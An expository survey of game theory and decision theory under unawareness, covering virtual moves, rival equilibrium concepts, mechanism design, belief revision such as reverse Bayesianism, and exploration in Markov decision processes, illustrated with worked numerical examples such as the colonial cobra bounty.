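The example has four players, two versions of A and two of B. The A who believes in Γᴬ moves in both Γᵐ and Γᴬ, but she gets a payoff only if chance picked Γᴬ, so she does best by playing as well as she can in Γᴬ. The Nash equilibria of the joined game therefore match the generalized equilibria one to one. A theorem by Salonen guarantees that the joined game has a Nash equilibrium, even if it has infinitely many players, because each player has finitely many strategies and a payoff that depends on finitely many others. The joined game can be very large, and Halpern and Rêgo left open how to find equilibria efficiently.

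### Virtual moves

In the games described so far, no player suspects that she is missing anything. To model awareness of unawareness, Halpern and Rêgo let a player's picture of the game contain virtual moves, which are placeholders for moves that she suspects exist but cannot describe. For example, an army may suspect that the enemy has a new weapon without being able to imagine what it is. The army can include a virtual move for the enemy and assign payoffs that reflect how bad it expects the result to be. Those payoffs may give it a reason to seek peace. A player can also include virtual moves for herself and put off a decision in the hope of discovering what they are.

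Suppose that A is unaware that B can play down but suspects that he has some second move. If she guesses that this move would give her more than 1 and B more than 2, she plays across. If she guesses that it would give her less than 1, she plays down. The model allows either guess, and the suspected move, called a virtual move, need not correspond to any real one. So the model shows what follows from A's suspicion, but not what she ought to suspect.

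Chess players are aware of all the legal moves but cannot work out all their consequences. A chess program searches a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position. Halpern and Rêgo treat the unexplored rest of the game as a virtual move and the score as its payoff. They consider this a much more reasonable description of chess than the complete game tree.

The existence proof still works with virtual moves, and even when the players have no common view of the game. They can disagree about who moves when, what others can observe, what the payoffs are and how likely each chance move is. In the most general version, each player's picture can come from a different underlying game, and only the modeler's has to match reality. Allowing these differences is useful even when everyone is fully aware.

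### Feinberg and Li

The economist Yossi Feinberg developed a similar theory at about the same time. Feinberg's *Subjective Reasoning* (2004) showed that a little uncertainty about unawareness can lead rational players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, although the standard theory predicts that they always defect. Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2020) gives a ten-round example. Both players are aware that they can defect, but each thinks the other has never thought of it. Each gets 2 a round when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. After the first defection, both would be fully aware and would defect in every remaining round, getting 0. Each therefore plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, expecting a total of 21, and is surprised when the other also defects in the tenth.

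In another of Feinberg's examples, mistaken beliefs about awareness hurt both players. Alice chooses a row and Bob a column, and Alice's payoff comes first:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| a₂ | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| a₃ | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Alice and Bob are both aware of every move, and the only Nash equilibrium is a₂ and b₁. But Alice thinks Bob is unaware of a₃. Without a₃, the best equilibrium for both is a₁ and b₂, so she expects him to play b₂ and plays a₃ to get 4. Bob knows that she thinks this, so he plays b₃. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1, instead of the 2 each would get in the equilibrium.

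Feinberg's early models are syntactic. They list what each player is aware of, what each is aware that the others are aware of, and so on, while Halpern and Rêgo use the map ℱ instead. In his early model of game trees, what a player is aware of also determines which game she believes is being played. Halpern and Rêgo think this is too restrictive, because two players can be aware of the same moves and still disagree about how a third sees the game.

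Halpern and Rêgo also disagree with Feinberg about how to model players who are unaware that some other player exists. Feinberg's *Games with Incomplete Awareness* (2005) works out the payoffs these players expect by giving the missing player a "default action". Halpern and Rêgo object that it is unclear what this action should be, or why two people unaware of the same player should assume the same one. Feinberg's 2020 version requires only that the payoffs a player has in mind match those of the fuller game for some action of the missing player, and this action can vary with what the others do. It also builds its model entirely from collections of ordinary games, so the two approaches are now much closer.

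The economist Li proposed another variant in 2006. As Halpern and Rêgo describe it, a player who has the same moves at the same point in two of her pictures of the game must do the same thing in both. Li's model covers only games in which players see all earlier moves, but the rule can be extended to the A and B game. A has the same two moves in Γᴬ and Γᴮ and must play down in Γᴮ, so she would have to play down in Γᴬ too, even if she were almost certain that B was aware of his better move. Halpern and Rêgo impose no such rule, since discovering a move can completely change how someone wants to play.

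### Is equilibrium the right concept?

In *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (2009), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use a set of game trees, some with fewer moves than others. A player at a node in one tree can have an information set in a tree with fewer moves. That information set shows both what she knows and what she is aware of, so a separate record of awareness is unnecessary. They consider their framework simpler than Halpern and Rêgo's.

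They also show why giving an unforeseen event probability zero isn't enough. A decision maker has to choose between two policies, one right for normal conditions and the other for a crisis. An expert who can see the conditions recommends one of them. Both people lose 1 if the policy is wrong, and the expert loses a further 10 by lying. Suppose the expert recommends the crisis policy. If the decision maker had thought of a crisis but given it probability zero, the best explanation is that there is a crisis after all, and she follows the advice. If she has never thought of a crisis, she can only conclude that the expert is behaving irrationally, and she ignores the advice.

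Heifetz and colleagues disagree with Halpern and Rêgo mainly about equilibrium. In an equilibrium, players have correct expectations about one another's strategies, perhaps because they have played before or have agreed on what to do. Heifetz and colleagues find this hard to justify when a player's whole view of the game can change during play. They instead use extensive-form rationalizability, which requires only that players hold beliefs that explain what the others have done so far, if possible as rational play.

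Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, takes the objection further. Player 1 can do a job herself or delegate it to player 2. She is aware of two things he might do, and delegating looks better to her in either case. But he has a third option, which he prefers and she has never thought of. He takes it and gets 10, while she gets 0. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium under every concept in the literature, but it cannot be a stable pattern of behaviour, because after one round she is aware of the third option and will do the job herself. *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025) makes a similar point about marriages, which can break up because of what the partners discover in them.

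Schipper's remedy is a discovery process in which, after each round, the players move to a new version of the game that includes whatever they have just discovered. Schipper proves that from any finite game, rational play can lead to a version in which further rational play reveals nothing new, and that this version has an equilibrium in which what the players see never contradicts their beliefs. For the proof, Schipper assumes that players care only about the current round. Otherwise, someone might hold back a surprising move to keep the others unaware of it.

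The final version can still leave people unaware. If A has never thought of B's down, she plays down every time, so B never moves and she never finds out. The objection therefore applies only where play reveals something new, and only if an equilibrium is meant to describe how people end up playing after many rounds. For a single round, analyzing the game between A and B hardly requires assuming equilibrium. A can work out the threshold of 1/2 from the fact that an aware B prefers 3 to 2 and an unaware B has no choice. Extensive-form rationalizability gives the same threshold and also excludes the equilibrium in which an aware B would play across. Where the players' reasoning does not determine what they will do, as in Feinberg's game without a₃, Heifetz and colleagues have the better case, since strangers have no obvious way to form matching expectations.

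### Mixed strategies and mechanism design

A player can randomize by picking a complete plan at random before the game, which is called a mixed strategy, or by randomizing separately at each information set, which is called a behavior strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy exactly when players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember what they knew and did. A player who is unaware of some moves cannot pick at random among all the complete plans, because she cannot conceive of the plans that use those moves.

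Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, show that perfect recall is still enough for Kuhn's theorem to hold if it includes never losing awareness and one more condition is met. A player who reaches a point that she can't explain by the moves she is aware of must not invent a false past. The converse holds only if awareness stays constant along each path of play, which excludes discoveries. Halpern and Rêgo's existence proof also relies on Kuhn's theorem, but applies it to the joined game, which is an ordinary game with perfect recall.

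Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead players to it. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) consider, among other cases, a buyer who wants to hire the cheapest seller for a complex project but is unaware of some factors that affect its cost. A seller might mention that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb. This tautology carries no information, but it makes the buyer aware of the possibility. The buyer could not have asked about it, and the seller may prefer not to mention it.

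In their mechanism, the participants report their costs or values to a mediator, who tells everyone about all the items that anyone has mentioned. The participants then extend their reports to cover these items, and the process repeats until nobody adds anything. The payments make honest reporting the best strategy whatever the others do. If one participant alone is the first to report the complete list, the others pay for a reward to that participant. The mechanism chooses the best outcome given everything that anyone is aware of, and a version of it never runs a deficit. However, someone who suspects that they are unaware of something may refuse to take part, for fear of having to pay for what others bring up.

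Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, give an example with two sellers and three cost items:

| | First report | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | a: 23, b: 41 (total 64) | a: 23, b: 41, c: 16 (total 80) |
| Seller 2 | b: 38, c: 29 (total 67) | a: 19, b: 38, c: 29 (total 86) |

In an ordinary auction that pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid, seller 1 would win on the first reports and receive 67. If the contract also required item c, the work would cost seller 1 80. In Pram and Schipper's version of this auction, seller 1 still wins but receives 86. Neither seller listed all three items at first, so neither earns the reward for raising awareness. In this auction the buyer pays any such reward, so sellers are not charged for what their rivals bring up.

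## What should an agent believe and do when new possibilities come to light?

When a seller tells a buyer that there may or may not be an unexploded bomb near the railway station, the buyer has to decide how likely a bomb is and whether to change any of her other beliefs. The usual way to revise beliefs is conditioning, in which an agent discards the worlds that the evidence rules out, then rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. But the buyer has no evidence for or against a bomb, and the worlds she had in mind left the matter out, so she needs to add new worlds, which conditioning can't do.

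### Reverse Bayesianism

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed a rule that most later work either uses or disputes. In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, the original four plus five new ones. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each original state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

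In either case, the relative likelihood of events she already had in mind stays fixed. If π₀ is her probability before the discovery and π₁ her probability after it, then

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

for any such events E and F, provided she thought F possible. Suppose the buyer thinks that a project will finish on time with probability 2/3 and late with probability 1/3, and then realises that the builder might abandon it. She can move to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but finishing on time must remain twice as likely as finishing late.

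Karni and Vierø derive this from an assumption about choice. Suppose one bet pays if the project finishes on time, another pays if it finishes late, and both pay the same if the builder abandons it. If the buyer preferred the first bet before she thought of abandonment, she should still prefer it afterward. The rule does not determine how likely she should think abandonment is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's initial probabilities either.

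A person who finds out that she had overlooked something may also lose confidence in her old probabilities. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even a slight doubt about a prior can change the probability she acts on. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives p a probability of 1/2 and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3, and she acts on whichever prior she finds most credible. When she becomes aware of q, she has to extend both priors to cover it, and there are many ways to extend each. If she spreads the 90% evenly over ten extensions of the first prior, each gets 9%. If she also puts the whole 10% on one extension of the second, that extension is now the most credible, and her probability for p jumps to 2/3. She appears to violate reverse Bayesianism, even though she has applied it to each prior and to her confidence in them.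 The jump occurs because she acts on a single prior, and her probability for p would not change if she averaged over all of them.

### Shadow propositions

In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) make the more basic objection that a discovery can itself be evidence. Someone who thinks he knows all the relevant facts may see a colleague do odd things and conclude that the colleague is irrational. If he then becomes aware of something he had never considered, he has reason to think that he didn't understand the situation and that the colleague may have had good reasons.

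To model this, Halpern and Piermont add probabilities to Halpern and Rêgo's revised logic, in which each world has its own language. They also separate the real propositions, which the agent understands, from shadow propositions, which are placeholders for facts that she suspects exist but cannot name. When she becomes aware of a formula φ, her beliefs change in three steps:

1. She discards every world that has no room for the discovery, meaning that it has fewer shadow propositions than φ has primitive propositions new to her.
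2. In each remaining world, she matches every new proposition with a different shadow proposition and puts it in that one's place, with the same truth value. This matching is called a replacement scheme. If several schemes seem plausible, she can make a copy of the world for each and divide its probability among the copies.
3. She rescales, so that the copies of a world t together have probability Pr(t)/Pr(worlds with room).

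Suppose that Ann has been watching her colleague Bob. Let p be "Bob has good reasons for what he is doing". Someone asks her whether the firm is about to be audited, which has never crossed her mind. Call this new proposition p′. The question carries no information about whether there will be an audit. Ann's probabilities, invented here for illustration, might change like this:

| World | Shadow propositions | p | Before | After |
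|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | true | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | q | false | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | none | true | 0.1 | discarded |
| 4 | none | false | 0.5 | discarded |

Her probability for p rises from 0.4 to 0.75 only because she has become aware of p′. The odds of p against not-p rise from 2:3 to 3:1, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 2:3. In Halpern and Piermont's own example, the agent considers only two worlds, one with a shadow proposition and one without, and p is true in the world with it. Becoming aware of p′ makes him certain of p.

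The two approaches are closer than this suggests, because worlds 1 and 2 keep their relative probabilities. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the growth of awareness from the conditioning that comes with it, and shows that the overall change satisfies reverse Bayesianism exactly when the conditioning is trivial. If Ann had already been certain that she was missing something, she would have discarded no worlds and her probability for p would have stayed at 0.4. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a reasonable rule only if the agent was already certain that she was unaware of something.

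A discovery can also make an agent less certain. Suppose she considers only one world possible, where the shadow proposition q is true and the shadow proposition q′ is false. When she becomes aware of p, she may not know whether it matches q or q′. If she gives probability α to p matching q, then p also has probability α. She could not have chosen α in advance, because she was unaware of p, and the transition rule allows any value.

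The rule places no constraint on an agent who gave the discovery probability zero, which is when people are most surprised. If Ann had been certain that she had thought of everything, she could believe anything afterwards. Halpern and Piermont give several axioms that are valid for the rule, but they had not found a complete set, from which every valid formula follows. The models also grow quickly with more than one agent. In one two-agent example, three worlds become eight. If the other agents don't notice that Ann has become aware of p′, the new model must include worlds for their outdated beliefs about her, and more worlds for her beliefs about those beliefs.

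### Should a restaurant post its rating?

Anyone deciding whether to mention something new has to predict how the listener will interpret it. Halpern and Piermont illustrate this with restaurants that health inspectors grade from A to F. A restaurant with an A will post it in the window, so customers can infer that a restaurant that doesn't post its grade has a B at best. Restaurants with a B will then post theirs too, and so on down the scale, until all except perhaps those with an F have done so. Economists have used this argument to conclude that firms will make many financial disclosures without regulation. But a customer who has never heard of the grades infers nothing when a restaurant doesn't post one.

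Suppose there are three levels of quality, worth 1, 2 and 3 to the patron, and each has its own rating. The patron is unaware of the ratings and thinks the lowest quality has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If the middle-quality restaurant posts its rating, he may correctly take it to mean quality 2. Or he may think that the inspectors only pick out the best restaurants, so that this rating covers both lower levels.

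| What the patron sees | Probability of quality 1, 2, 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 7/4 |
| Middle rating, read correctly | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Middle rating, read as coarse | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 4/3 |

The best restaurant always posts its rating, and the worst has no reason to. The middle one should post only if it is confident enough that the patron will read the rating correctly. How confident it must be depends on how it sets its price. If it has to name one price in advance, and the patron infers nothing from the price, it can charge 7/4 without posting and be sure of a sale. If it posts, it can charge 2, but the patron buys only if he reads the rating correctly, so posting is more profitable only if the chance of that is above 7/8. An above-average restaurant may therefore choose not to post a good inspection rating.

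### Looking for new actions

In these examples, someone else brings up the new possibility, but an agent can also go looking for one. In Schipper's discovery processes, players come across new moves simply by playing, whereas Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, treat the search as a choice with its own drawbacks. One of their examples is a humanoid robot with more than 20 degrees of freedom, whose designers can program a few useful sequences of movements, such as walking on level ground, but not one for every kind of terrain.

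They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions. It consists of

- a set S of states, which here are situations the agent can be in, such as a robot's position;
- a set A of actions;
- P(s, s′, a), the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′;
- R(s, s′, a), the reward for that step.

The probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. The agent wants a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gives a high average reward.

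In an MDP with unawareness, the agent knows only some of the actions, but it can play a special action, explore, which may reveal a new one. D(j, t) is the probability that exploring reveals a new action when j actions are left to discover in the current state and t − 1 attempts there have failed. If someone is looking for the power button on a new phone, D rises with t, because there are fewer places left to check. If a mathematician is looking for a proof, D falls, because each failure makes it more likely that there is no proof. If the search picks possibilities at random, D stays constant.

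If there is one undiscovered action, the chance of missing it in t attempts is (1 − D(1,1)) × … × (1 − D(1,t)). This equals (t+2)/(2(t+1)) when D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², and 1/(t+1) when D(1,t) = 1/(t+1).

| Attempts | Chance of missing it, D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)² | Chance of missing it, D(1,t) = 1/(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

In the first case, an agent that explores forever still misses the action half the time. In the second, it eventually finds the action. Halpern and colleagues prove that the difference depends on the sum D(1,1) + … + D(1,T):

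| As T grows, the sum | Learning to play near-optimally is |
|---|---|
| stays below some finite bound, with every D(1,t) below 1 | impossible to guarantee |
| grows like m₁ ln(ln T + 1) + m₂ | possible, but takes exponential time |
| is at least m₁ ln T + m₂ | possible in polynomial time |

Here m₁ is a positive constant and m₂ is any constant. The negative results hold even if the agent knows how many actions there are and what the highest reward is. If there is only one state, they depend on D(j,t) instead, where j is the number of undiscovered actions. A designer who expects D to fall too quickly should therefore pay engineers to find the actions. A robot helicopter, however, can learn in polynomial time by random search. Once the designer divides its controls into steps, they have a finite number of settings, so D is constant.

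The algorithm that achieves the positive results, URMAX, extends an earlier one called RMAX. RMAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough in a state gives the highest possible reward, so it keeps trying such actions until it has good estimates. URMAX treats explore in the same way. It plays explore K₀ times in a state, where K₀ is the smallest number for which

D(1,1) + … + D(1,K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ).

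URMAX stops exploring a state after K₀ attempts find no new action. K₀ is large enough that, if the state has an undiscovered action, the chance of missing it is at most δ/(4N), where N is an upper bound on the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With ten states, δ = 0.04 and D(1,t) = 1/(t+1), K₀ is about 1,500. The agent doesn't need to know the number of states or actions, or the highest reward, because URMAX starts with low estimates and keeps raising them. Between increases, it plays its best policy for long enough that the experiments hardly lower its average reward.

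The agent has to know D, the probability of discovery. Halpern and colleagues describe D as the agent's subjective probability, but their proofs assume it is the true one. An agent that overestimates D will stop exploring too soon.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that knows all its actions but not all the states. A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy from rewards and usually stores an estimate of each state's value. When this agent reaches a state it was unaware of, it has no estimate, so it starts with the average estimate for the states it knows. Zhu and colleagues prove that its average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

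The 2025 model is presented as the first mathematical treatment of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, but Halpern and colleagues had already considered unknown states in 2010. They thought these posed no major problem, since RMAX can already handle new states if the actions are known. The guarantee in the 2025 model also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that every action in every state has at least a small minimum chance of leading to every other state. As a result, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes will very probably have seen every state within the first 100, so finding new states is never the hard part. The second, the "homeland condition", is that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known one. This largely excludes cases where something unknown is much better than anything familiar, which is when exploring matters most.

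### Wrong beliefs about causes

An agent may also overlook how one thing affects another. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) use structural equations, which give the value of each variable in terms of others. The agent assigns probabilities to various sets of equations, called causal models. In each period she sets some variables, observes others and revises her beliefs.

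Their main example is the story of a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. The bounty leads locals to hunt cobras but also to breed them, which the governor has not thought of. His payoff is −2 for each unit of snakes and a further −1 if he has to pay the bounty.

| | Governor's model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of snakes | 1 − hunting | 1 − hunting + 2 × breeding |
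| With a bounty | 0 snakes, payoff −1 | 2 snakes, payoff −5 |
| Without a bounty | 1 snake, payoff −2 | 1 snake, payoff −2 |

The governor expects −1 from the bounty and gets −5. His model gave this outcome probability zero, so he cannot condition on it. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent a conditional probability system, which specifies what the agent would believe after any observation, including ones the agent thought impossible. This fills the gap that the 2020 rule left, but only by stipulation. The governor adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty because the modeller has decided that he would.

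An agent may never discover that its beliefs are wrong. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They expect a payoff of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they don't. The sun rises every day, as they predicted, so they have no reason to change their beliefs or skip the ritual. This is a steady state, meaning that the agent's action is best given its beliefs and the results never change those beliefs.

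If nothing happens by chance and the agent's system covers the true model, she always ends up in a steady state, but with chance events she may not. Suppose she can go left or right, and each succeeds half the time. She is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. If she keeps going right, she will see it succeed only half the time and conclude that left is better. Going left will then lead her to the opposite conclusion, and she will switch back and forth forever.

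### The chance and the value of a surprise

None of these agents suspects that her set of models is incomplete. To describe one who does, Halpern and colleagues add two quantities: ξ(a), her estimate of the chance that action a will have a result she cannot explain, and v*, her guess at what such a surprise would be worth. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (expected value of a under her current models).

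The expected value includes today's payoff and the discounted value of later decisions, in which the agent may be surprised again. Another rule, τ, changes ξ based on what she observes.

Suppose the tribe weights each day 0.9 times as much as the day before. Performing the ritual forever is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Skipping it once and then resuming it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81 if nothing surprising happens. If they think skipping has a 10% chance of leading to a surprise and performing the ritual has none, skipping once is worthwhile only if 0.1v* + 0.9 × 81 > 90, so v* must exceed 171. They would have to expect the discovery to nearly double the value of their future. If the chance were 50%, a v* above 99 would be enough.

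The same formula can make an agent more cautious. In a calculation that ignores later periods, a governor who valued a surprise at −5 would have decided against the bounty if he had put the chance of a surprise above 25%.

The results therefore depend heavily on numbers that the agent has to supply. Halpern and colleagues leave ξ, τ and v* open in the 2026 paper, just as the 2010 paper takes D as given. Sometimes the structure of the search determines D, as with the helicopter. Otherwise the agent might estimate the chance of a discovery from how often she has made one before. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules of this kind, which statisticians developed for problems such as predicting whether the next animal caught will belong to a new species. If an agent has taken T samples and found k different kinds of thing, the probability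 that the next will be of a new kind is

(αk + θ)/(T + θ).

A higher θ means that she initially expected more novelty, and a higher α means that past novelties do more to raise her expectation of further ones. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the probability is 1/(T+1), a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838. This probability falls slowly enough that she is certain to find something new eventually. With α = 1/2 and θ = 1, if she has found four kinds in nine samples, she gives a fifth kind a probability of 0.3. These rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism, and Schipper shows how to work out α and θ from a person's choices between bets.

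The rules assume that the agent takes every sample in a similar way, so the order of the results doesn't matter. This is plausible for catching animals, but less so for a mathematician who changes her approach after each failed proof.

They also do not help an agent choose v*, since she can know how often surprises occur without knowing what the next one will be worth. The reinforcement-learning models contain two simple answers. URMAX initially treats exploring as if it gave the highest possible reward, and the agent of Zhu and colleagues assumes that a new state is as good as the average known one. The first assumption would have encouraged the governor to try the bounty. An agent could instead use the average worth of her past surprises, but the 2026 model has a single v* for all actions, so the governor would have to value an unforeseen result of paying for dead cobras the same as an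 unforeseen result of sending someone to study them.
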